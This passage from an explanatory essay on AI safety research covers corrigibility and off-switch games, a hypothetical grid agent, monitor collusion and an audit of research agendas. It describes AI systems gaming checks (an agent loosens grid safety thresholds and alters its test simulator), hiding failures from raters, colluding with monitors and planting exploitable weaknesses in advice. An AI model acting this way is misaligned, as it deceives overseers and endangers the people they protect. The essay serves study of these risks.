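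| An AI kept unsure of its goal | Model: too much confidence in a wrong goal | Outcome, interaction | State: decisions pass to a human who may see less than the AI |
| More feedback from people | Model: gaps in what the AI has learned about their wishes | Outcome, interaction | State: the AI learns the raters' blind spots more exactly |
| More information for the human | State: facts the overseer cannot see | Outcome, model | Interaction: the AI may consult her less |
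| A model of what the human saw | State: feedback based on a partial view | Outcome, interaction | Model: the feedback may fit several goals, some of them worse |
| Tests that look like real use | State: the overseer's ignorance of the AI's goals | Outcome, interaction | State: the AI may take real people for simulated ones |
| Tests of the whole group, and one agent in charge of the result | Interaction | Model: a wrong goal that all the agents share | None known |
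| Commitments and channels between agents | Interaction | Model, outcome | Interaction: the agents can also collude or make threats |

According to *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), research on keeping an AI unsure of its goal has mostly considered one AI at a time. The paper extends the off-switch game to several AIs.

Mismatches are easy to miss because the mitigation often does what it is meant to do. Developers who collect ten times as many comparisons from raters will estimate more precisely what the raters approve of. But if the raters see only a log in which failures are hidden, as in the CUDA example, the extra comparisons make it more certain that training will favour hiding failures, so showing the raters a fuller log would help more.

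Work by Hägele and colleagues suggests that another mismatch will become more common. They split a model's bias into the distance between its average behaviour and the training objective, and the distance between that objective and what the developers intended. They worry that the second distance will come to dominate where the objective is badly specified, because scatter and the first distance both shrink as models improve. Developers who respond with more repeated runs would then be working on a shrinking part of the problem.

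### More information can lead to fewer questions

Some side effects are harder to predict. An assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, so one might expect it to ask more often as she learns more. Garber and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.9 that this can fail. In their example, a variant of the File Deletion Game, the operating system has three possible versions and the code has two types. All six combinations are equally likely, and only the assistant sees the code type. Running the code pays:

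| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code has an average payoff of (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The assistant's best policy is to ask about both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

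Now suppose she sees the full version number. If the assistant still asks about both types, she refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −2, and agrees on 1.1, where it is 0.5. The payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. Her answers are right for code B on every version but wrong for code A on both older versions. She refuses on 1.0, where code A would gain 1, and agrees on 1.1, where it loses 2. The assistant therefore does better if it runs code A without asking.

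| What the human sees | Best policy for the assistant | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the version | Asks about both types | 1 |
| Full version | Runs code A, asks about code B | 4/3 |
| Full version and code type | Asks about both types | 5/3 |

The payoff rises at each step, but deference falls before it recovers. Developers who stopped at the second step would have a better-informed human and an assistant that bypasses her half the time. They could then either show her the code type or require the assistant to always ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes this requirement by making deference a separate objective that outranks the task. The paper proves that this ensures deference in a single round, even when the human and the AI see different things. In the example above, always asking would lower the payoff from 4/3 to 7/6, and the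 human would still approve code A on version 1.1 by mistake.

Giving the assistant less information can also backfire (Proposition 4.11). In the example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. A novice gains 2, 3 or 4 points if there are few, some or many bugs, while an expert loses 4, loses 1 or gains 2. The programmer knows her own skill, and the assistant sees the number of bugs. The assistant asks first when there are few or some bugs, and fixes them without asking when there are many, because then both a novice and an expert gain.

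Suppose the assistant can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many". Fixing the bugs without asking is then worth 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 points over the four cases, compared with 7 if it asks and experts refuse. So it asks only when there are few bugs, which is one case in three instead of two in three. If it could not see the number of bugs at all, it would always ask. Developers who hide some information from an AI to make it more cautious could therefore make it less cautious, unless they hide that information completely.

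Messages have similar effects. In the example for Proposition 5.7, the assistant meets one of three situations, two of which can be as rare as we like. If it cannot send messages, it asks in all three, for a payoff of 7.5. A choice of two messages raises the best payoff to 9.75. The assistant can achieve this by asking only in the two rare situations, with a message to say which it is in, and acting alone in the common one. With three messages it can describe every situation, and it does best to ask every time. (On the exact payoffs in the paper, two messages also allow an equally good plan in which the assistant always asks, but a slight increase in one payoff makes acting alone strictly better.)

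The example for Proposition 5.8 compares how an assistant behaves when the human can send it one of two messages and when she can't. With messages, it asks her in 40% of cases and acts alone in 20%. Without them, it asks in only 20%, drops the task in the other 80%, and never acts alone. Someone who counted only the questions would think that cutting off her messages had weakened her control, so it is better to count unapproved actions as well.

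In these games, extra information and messages never lower the payoff if both sides follow the best joint policy. But real overseers may not consider why the AI is asking. Garber and colleagues give an example in which showing more information to a human who ignores this lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. The extra detail leads her to refuse a request that looks bad on average, even though the AI would make it only when it was good.

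### When asking is costly

Garber and colleagues assume that asking questions has no downside. In practice, a person has to stop and think while the AI waits. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that an optimal assistant weighs this delay and effort against the value of the answer, so it will sometimes act on an uncertain guess. In the first hotel example, asking Alice gains 8 points over booking at once. In the second, where the assistant is 90% sure she will like the hotel, asking gains only 0.5. If each question loses her 1 point, the assistant asks only in the first case.

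The burden of asking people questions also limits a remedy for human error. People judge long plans badly, so a designer might have the AI propose one small step at a time. But the number of questions grows with the number of steps, and Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug. They suggest that an assistant that sometimes acts unasked, but still stops when told to, may be safe enough to be useful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has the AI learn from its rewards when to act unasked and when to defer, so its deference does not depend on staying unsure of what people want.

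Freedman and Gleave found that adding "wait" to the human's possible replies helps in repeated tasks. Suppose an AI has 100 rounds, and its first proposal would do harm. If the human can only approve the proposal or order a shutdown, the AI may stay on despite a shutdown order, because it could still propose something better next time. Replying "wait" lets her reject the proposal and keep the AI running. If she orders a shutdown instead, the AI can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to offer.

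Reducing the penalty for asking a human questions does not help if the human would ignore them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. A fast grasp is worth 430 points if the rack is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot can tell from its sensors whether the rack is damaged, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of damage. Her expected value for the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points, so she would approve it. A robot that expects this gains nothing by asking, even when it knows the rack is damaged and there is no penalty for asking.

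It helps if the robot and the operator agree on what a question means. If the robot asks only about damaged racks, the operator can infer from a question that the rack is damaged, and she can stop the robot. Suppose asking a question loses 100 points and the robot thinks there is an even chance that she is someone who would want to stop. Asking about a damaged rack then gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 points on average. If a rule required the robot to ask about every grasp, she would again be unable to infer anything from a question, and she would go back to approving. She could also learn from experience that the robot's proposals are dangerous, but only after it has dropped some loads.

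### An energy grid with several possible faults

Real failures can involve several kinds of uncertainty at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether the code passes regular simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

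The fault in their example is the objective. But suppose all that the engineers know is that a blackout followed a change to the code. The same agent could have caused it in several ways:

| Kind | Possible failure | Observation that points to it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One patch in 200 contains a random slip | Most reruns from the same code produce a sound patch | Compare several drafts, and release changes in stages with a way back |
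| Model: the goal | The agent loosens thresholds to score well | Nearly every run does this, even after engineers explain the danger | Correct the reward, and keep the simulator out of the agent's reach |
| Model: the grid | The agent uses the wrong load limit for a transformer | The agent restores the threshold when it gets the right limit | Correct the limit, and leave a margin for other errors |
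| State | Reviewers see only test results and approve a dangerous patch | They reject the same patch when they see every changed line | Show them the changes and independent sensor readings |
| Interaction | Another company's agent moves load onto the same line | The line overloads only when both agents are running | Test the agents together, and have them reserve capacity |

Suppose normal thresholds lead to four short outages a year, each causing 1 unit of damage. Looser thresholds lead to one a year, plus a 2% yearly chance of a blackout that causes 500 units. The true expected damage per year is 4 units with normal thresholds and 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 11 with loose ones. The reward counts a blackout as one more short outage, so the agent's figure for loose thresholds is only 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.02.

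The engineers first rerun the agent from the same starting code. It loosens the thresholds in 19 of 20 runs, so random slips are not the main cause, and a vote among runs would nearly always choose the loose thresholds. Next they give it the correct load limits and the real cost of a blackout, but leave its reward unchanged. It still loosens the thresholds, so it was not relying on false beliefs about the grid. It also loosens them when no other agents are running. When the engineers put the cost of 500 into the reward, the agent keeps the normal thresholds. Separately, they restore the old reward and show the reviewers every changed line, and the reviewers reject the patch.

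The failure requires both the designer's wrong reward and the reviewers' partial view, so fixing either one is enough to stop it. The engineers still have good reason to fix both. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a reward against a failure once they find it, but cannot list every possible failure in advance. Reviewers who see the changes may recognise a danger that nobody thought to put in the reward.

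If the new reward takes its estimate of blackout risk from the simulator, the engineers need to secure the simulator before they rely on that reward. Otherwise, an agent that can still alter the simulator could set the estimated risk to zero, which would lower the calculated loss from loose thresholds from 11 units back to 1.

Reviewers who must approve hundreds of changes a day may also stop reading them. As with the warehouse robot, a request for approval is more useful if it signals danger, so the engineers could ask for special review only when a change affects a safety threshold. They should not rely on the agent to flag such changes while it may be rewarded for hiding them. A simple program outside the agent's control can flag them by comparing the old and new thresholds.

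Other faults may remain after these repairs. If one patch in 200 still contains a random slip, comparing three drafts is now useful, because most drafts are sound. The agent and another company's agent could also overload a line together. Each agent's change may be safe alone, so reviewers who check only one agent's code will find nothing wrong. The two companies have to test their agents together or agree on a way to reserve capacity.

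### Signs of the wrong treatment

A failure that persists across repeated runs is probably not due to chance. Once averaging over more runs stops reducing the error, developers need another remedy. They can investigate whether the cause is a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal by checking whether the agent succeeds when the reward clearly favours the right answer.

If every correction to the reward leads to a new exploit, the proxy probably has many errors and the developers are fixing them one at a time. Weaker optimisation or continued feedback may then help more than another patch. If approval from raters rises while later inspections find more faults, the raters probably cannot see enough to find the faults, and more ratings will not help. Supplying facts is a mistake when the AI's goal is at fault. If an AI learns the relevant facts and carries on as before, as Mythos 5 did in the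 replay, more information probably won't help.

If a failure disappears in tests and returns in real use, the AI may be able to tell tests from real use, or the tests may leave out whatever triggers the failure. Developers can compare these explanations by adding the missing conditions to a test while keeping the obvious signs that it is a test.

If failures return only when agents work in groups, this suggests that developers have addressed problems in the individual agents but not in how they interact. But a group also does more work than one agent, which gives ordinary errors more chances to appear. If each of ten agents independently makes a serious mistake in 2% of runs, at least one of them will do so in about 18% of the group's runs. A fair comparison therefore gives a single agent the same total amount of work as the group.

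## What research agendas cover and what they leave out

Governments, companies and groups of researchers publish research agendas, which list the problems they want people to solve. Sorting those problems by kind of uncertainty is a quick way to look for neglected ones, but careless sorting can make a problem look neglected when it isn't.

### How to audit an agenda

An audit takes five steps:

1. List the agenda's problems, using its lowest level of headings.
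2. For each problem, ask what missing knowledge would make it go away, and who lacks that knowledge.
3. Label the problem accordingly, and note any second label that fits almost as well.
4. For each kind of uncertainty, look for a theorem, a controlled experiment and a measure that developers use in deployed systems.
5. If one of these seems to be missing, search the literature before calling it a gap.

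UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes the problem of training a reward model when human judges see only part of an AI's output. Showing the judges the full output would remove this problem, so it concerns the overseer's state uncertainty. By contrast, restricting an AI's access to a company's files belongs under "several or none", because it limits the damage from all four kinds of uncertainty without reducing any of them.

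### Counts from four agendas

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They call their work an agenda-focused complement to the International AI Safety Report, which 29 national governments back. It has 21 sections at the lowest level:

| Main uncertainty | Sections |
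|---|---|
| Outcome (1) | Quantitative verification |
| Model (2) | Specification of the system's purpose; effects on society |
| State (9) | Evaluations; loss-of-control assessment; secure access for evaluators; truthfulness; red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail); AI behaviour and cognition; monitoring; oversight of highly capable AI; monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem |
| Interaction (2) | Multi-agent interaction; infrastructure and institutions for AI agents |
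| Several or none (7) | Safety of organisations; training data; hazardous capabilities; resistance to attacks; models that anyone can download; design of AI agents; incident response |

Most of the last row deals with people who deliberately use AI to do harm, or with limiting damage whatever its cause.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans and lists 11 research areas for misalignment. Three mainly concern the goal that training instils: better use of feedback, training on a wider range of cases, and models that keep track of their own uncertainty. Four concern what an overseer cannot see: monitoring, interpretability, "amplified oversight" (AI helps people to judge AI), and control evaluations (a red team makes a model attempt harm to test the safeguards). The remaining four (security, safer design patterns,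 stress tests and safety cases) apply to several kinds of uncertainty.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 areas. The ones on game theory, reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods contain 14 problems between them:

- Outcome: very rare failures.
- Model: actions the designer did not foresee, tasks with many acceptable answers, flawed reward models, and AI that tracks its uncertainty over hypotheses.
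- State: selective disclosure by AI systems, tests on deliberately misaligned models, oversight protocols, hidden capabilities, deceptive alignment, and training an AI to give consistent answers.
- Interaction: predicting AI systems with limited computing power, and collusion.
- None: logical frameworks for reasoning.

The fourth agenda, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), is a funding call for research on groups of AI agents. Its four priorities are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and commitments, and oversight of agents in use.

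| Agenda | Problems | Outcome | Model | State | Interaction | Several or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 21 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Shah and colleagues | 11 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| UK AISI, three areas | 14 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, multi-agent call | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the three general agendas, 19 of the 46 problems mainly concern hidden facts, four concern interaction and two concern chance. Counting UK AISI's other eight areas would change these figures. Those areas include interpretability and AI control, which would probably add to the number about hidden facts.

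### Doubtful cases

Oversight is the hardest area to label. Shah and colleagues want people to judge an AI's output as well as if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Understanding the reasons would give people hidden facts about the AI, while the extra time would let them work out what follows from facts they already have. In their example, someone tries to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. She can see the whole board, so her difficulty is largely logical uncertainty. The three general agendas contain four problems of this sort. Moving them to the last column would cut the state total from 19 to 15, still more than any of the other three kinds.

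It can also be unclear which kind of uncertainty a rare failure involves. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* is about how to estimate the probability of a behaviour too rare to find by random sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of revealing this. If the bad inputs have nothing in common, the failures are a matter of chance, and the rate may be tolerable. But UK AISI also considers an AI that misbehaves only when it can predict that supervision will fail. Its failures are rare because it chooses when to misbehave, and the overseer does not know its goals.

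Quantitative verification, the other entry under outcome, includes proofs that a piece of code has a certain property. Such proofs resolve uncertainty about what follows from the code, which is again logical uncertainty. On the strictest sorting, none of the 46 problems is mainly about chance.

The interaction total depends partly on whether attackers count as other agents. If they do, resistance to attacks moves to the interaction column. Red-teaming could move too, because Bengio and colleagues include tests of several agents together. If both moved, their interaction total would rise from two to four.

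### Limits of counting

A list of problems is a poor guide to priorities. UK AISI warns in *Our priority research areas* that some topics have more detail because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, not because they matter more. It also chose areas that it thinks the field underrates, so a topic may be missing because many people already study it. It cannot publish all its research objectives because some of its work is sensitive. Anthropic calls its own list of research directions a "tasting menu" and adds that it is not a list of what the company is working on.

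The problems also differ in size. Bengio and colleagues' section on monitoring the AI ecosystem counts as one problem, although it covers six topics, from companies' internal use of AI to ways of tracing a model's origin.

The agendas are also not independent of each other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the previous edition, drew on work by UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. If the same problem appears in three agendas, two of them may have taken it from the third.

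According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* has only four priorities but offers up to $10 million. Neither total is broken down by kind of uncertainty, and some of the Alignment Project's grants may also fund research on groups of agents. Applicants to the multi-agent fund can expect a decision in autumn 2026, according to the call, so research under it can hardly have begun.

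### Theorems, experiments and measures in use

The fourth step of the audit looks beyond the agendas. One example of each type is enough to fill a cell:

| Kind | Theorem | Controlled experiment | Measure in deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Averaging independent runs reduces scatter | Repeated runs on science questions | Workspaces that limit what an agent can change |
| Model | A safe proxy must convey a minimum amount of information | Labels on unusual outputs reduce reward hacking | Penalties for departing from a trusted model |
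| State | Feedback based on a partial view can favour hiding errors | A second AI reports deception | Monitors on inputs, outputs and reasoning |
| Interaction | Enforceable contracts can make cooperation the best choice | A safety lead improves a team's results | Limits on how many agents run together |

No cell is empty, so research agendas cover each of the four kinds of uncertainty to some extent. That is a low standard, because the coverage may still be inadequate. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that nearly all frontier systems are monitored, but that the monitoring varies in rigour and attackers can defeat it. More serious gaps may lie within one kind of uncertainty, or in problems that involve two kinds.

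### Hidden facts among several agents

Some formal models, such as the partially observable Markov game, combine hidden facts with groups of agents. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also contains two problems that involve both.

One research area is information design, which studies what an AI with goals of its own will choose to reveal. Economists have models of cheap talk (claims that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check), of disclosures that others can verify, and of persuasion. These models usually assume that the speaker's goals are fixed. But an overseer can retrain an AI after seeing what it says, and an AI that knows this may say something else. UK AISI asks how this knowledge would affect debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. It also asks whether a designer could get more information out of a deceptive AI by restricting the form of its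 messages.

The other problem is collusion between an AI and its monitors. If three monitors each independently miss 10% of an agent's misconduct, together they miss 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three share a hidden goal with the agent and stay silent. The chance of a miss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, and adding more monitors of the same type cannot bring it below 5%. UK AISI therefore asks what "independent" has to mean for such a scheme to work. Shah and colleagues likewise require any safety argument that relies on AI monitors to remain valid even if the AIs try to collude.

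The charge that the agendas omit this combination is therefore wrong, but the problem is still open. Li and colleagues' guarantee for a monitor and an agent, for instance, assumes that the monitor maximises its reward for correct reports. A monitor with a hidden goal might give up that reward.

### What human raters believe

A second possible gap is the lack of models of what human raters think happened when they approve an AI's work. UK AISI already treats reward modelling under partial information as an established problem and cites Lang and colleagues. It adds that researchers can model flaws in human judgment as a shortage of time, which matters for raters who could in principle check everything.

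Shah and colleagues treat the topic as less urgent. They suggest modelling people's systematic errors and correcting for them if these errors cause problems in practice. But a developer may not notice the problems. In the CUDA example, raters who trust a log that shows no errors give high scores to an assistant that hides its failures, so the scores provide no warning. The developer would discover the problem only by checking some runs in another way.

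This line of work most needs evidence from real people instead of simulated raters. In a simple experiment, researchers would take runs whose results they know, show people the logs, and ask how likely each log is to hide a failure. If a belief model predicts an answer of 50% and people typically say 20%, developers should not use the model to correct people's ratings.

### Catastrophic and merely poor results

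Until recently, research agendas lacked a theory that separates catastrophes from disappointing results. Marklund and colleagues found that earlier work on corrupted rewards, on distances between reward functions and on checking an AI's values all measured performance against the best possible result. Their own definition of catastrophic performance supplies other reference points.

Researchers now have to prove results that use the definition. One difficulty is that it depends on the programming language used to describe the world. Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar answers, but leave open whether there is a deeper reason for this.

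### Measures for whole groups

Developers use some group-level measures, so the claim that they use none is also wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe several in a companion report on AI agents. Anthropic's Managed Agents framework limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how many times they can pass a task on. Tencent Cloud's sandbox gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, so a failure in one cannot spread to others on the same machine.

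Limiting the levels of delegation can greatly reduce the number of agents involved. If each agent may pass work to three others, two levels involve at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents, while ten levels could involve 88,573. But the limit only contains a failure and does not detect it. The teams that missed sepsis cases in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues had just nine agents, so a cap of 13 would not have helped them.

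In the same experiments, a safety lead with a written specification helped in bad runs as well as average ones. In the sepsis task, it brought even the 10th-percentile result back into the single-agent range. However, all the agents in a team ran on the same model and had the same goals, unlike agents that belong to different companies.

A narrower gap remains in how to detect dangerous behaviour in a population of agents with different owners. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in such groups do not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues add that no single party can put the necessary safeguards in place.

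### Whether thin coverage is a mistake

Uneven coverage may be sensible. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave out two of their four risk areas. One is mistakes, in which an AI does harm without realising it. For example, an AI running a power grid may overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged release and independent checks on the AI's actions, can make severe harm from such mistakes unlikely.

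The second omission is structural risk, which is harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues argue that these risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer is badly placed to create. They also expect some of their other work to help. For instance, if developers can train a model to follow any given target, governments can regulate what that target should be.

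The usual reply is that the next researcher may achieve more on a neglected problem, even a less dangerous one. Suppose one kind of failure starts with a 10% risk and another with 2%, and that n units of research divide a risk by 1 + n. Nine units have gone into the first, so its risk is down to 1%. A tenth unit would lower that risk by 0.09 percentage points, while a first unit on the other problem would lower its risk by one point. Even if research on the neglected problem were one-twentieth as productive, the next unit would do about as much good there.

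This reply assumes that research can reduce the risk, and it is stronger for interaction than for chance. Engineers already know how to use backups, caps and repeated trials, so a short list of research problems about chance is not alarming. But basic methods for groups of agents are still missing. Bengio and colleagues note that developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors or adversaries, and have yet to apply techniques from older multi-agent research to frontier systems. In July 2026, more than a year after Shah and colleagues set out their approach, the attack on Hugging Face also showed that a group of agents can do serious damage that one agent of similar ability probably could not.

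The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds this research, expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and wants its money to go to the rest. For example, companies have good reason to stop their own agents from obstructing one another, but less reason to pay for monitoring that protects everybody.

### Research by AI systems

AI systems may be able to do some of the missing research. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study found training methods that reduced ten alignment failures, but each failure was already well understood and had a score the agents could try to improve. Most of the gaps above lack such a score. Someone first has to decide what counts as a dangerous change in a population of agents, or ask real people what they believed when they rated an AI's work. Automated research may therefore speed up work on well-measured problems the most and leave the others further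 behind.

Developers disagree about how much to rely on AI to automate alignment research. Shah and colleagues see automation as a way to accelerate the research, and contrast this with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which made automation a central aim. They also think AI progress could become so fast that people would have little time to react to new problems, in which case AI systems might have to take on more of the safety work.

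Advice is harder to check than a score. UK AISI points out that the quality of advice on an experiment may not be clear until someone runs the experiment. One proposed remedy is to train an AI to give consistent answers, and an early version of this method nearly matched training on human labels. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and UK AISI warns that some of these methods could cause misalignment.

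An AI can serve a hidden goal while giving good advice. Suppose it answers 100 research questions, each with ten equally good answers, one of which also leaves a small weakness that the AI could exploit later. Picking among the good answers at random would leave about ten weaknesses. A misaligned AI could leave 100, and every answer would pass review. UK AISI calls this the exploitable search problem and wants training methods that force the AI to choose more randomly among acceptable answers. In this example, random choice would prevent about 90 of the 100 weaknesses without reviewers needing to know the hidden goal.

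Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, although nobody has verified that the supervisors are aligned. Bengio and colleagues want companies to measure how far this has gone, including how research effort is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated capabilities work. If companies also recorded which safety problems the automated work addressed, they could check whether it included problems that do not yet have a score.
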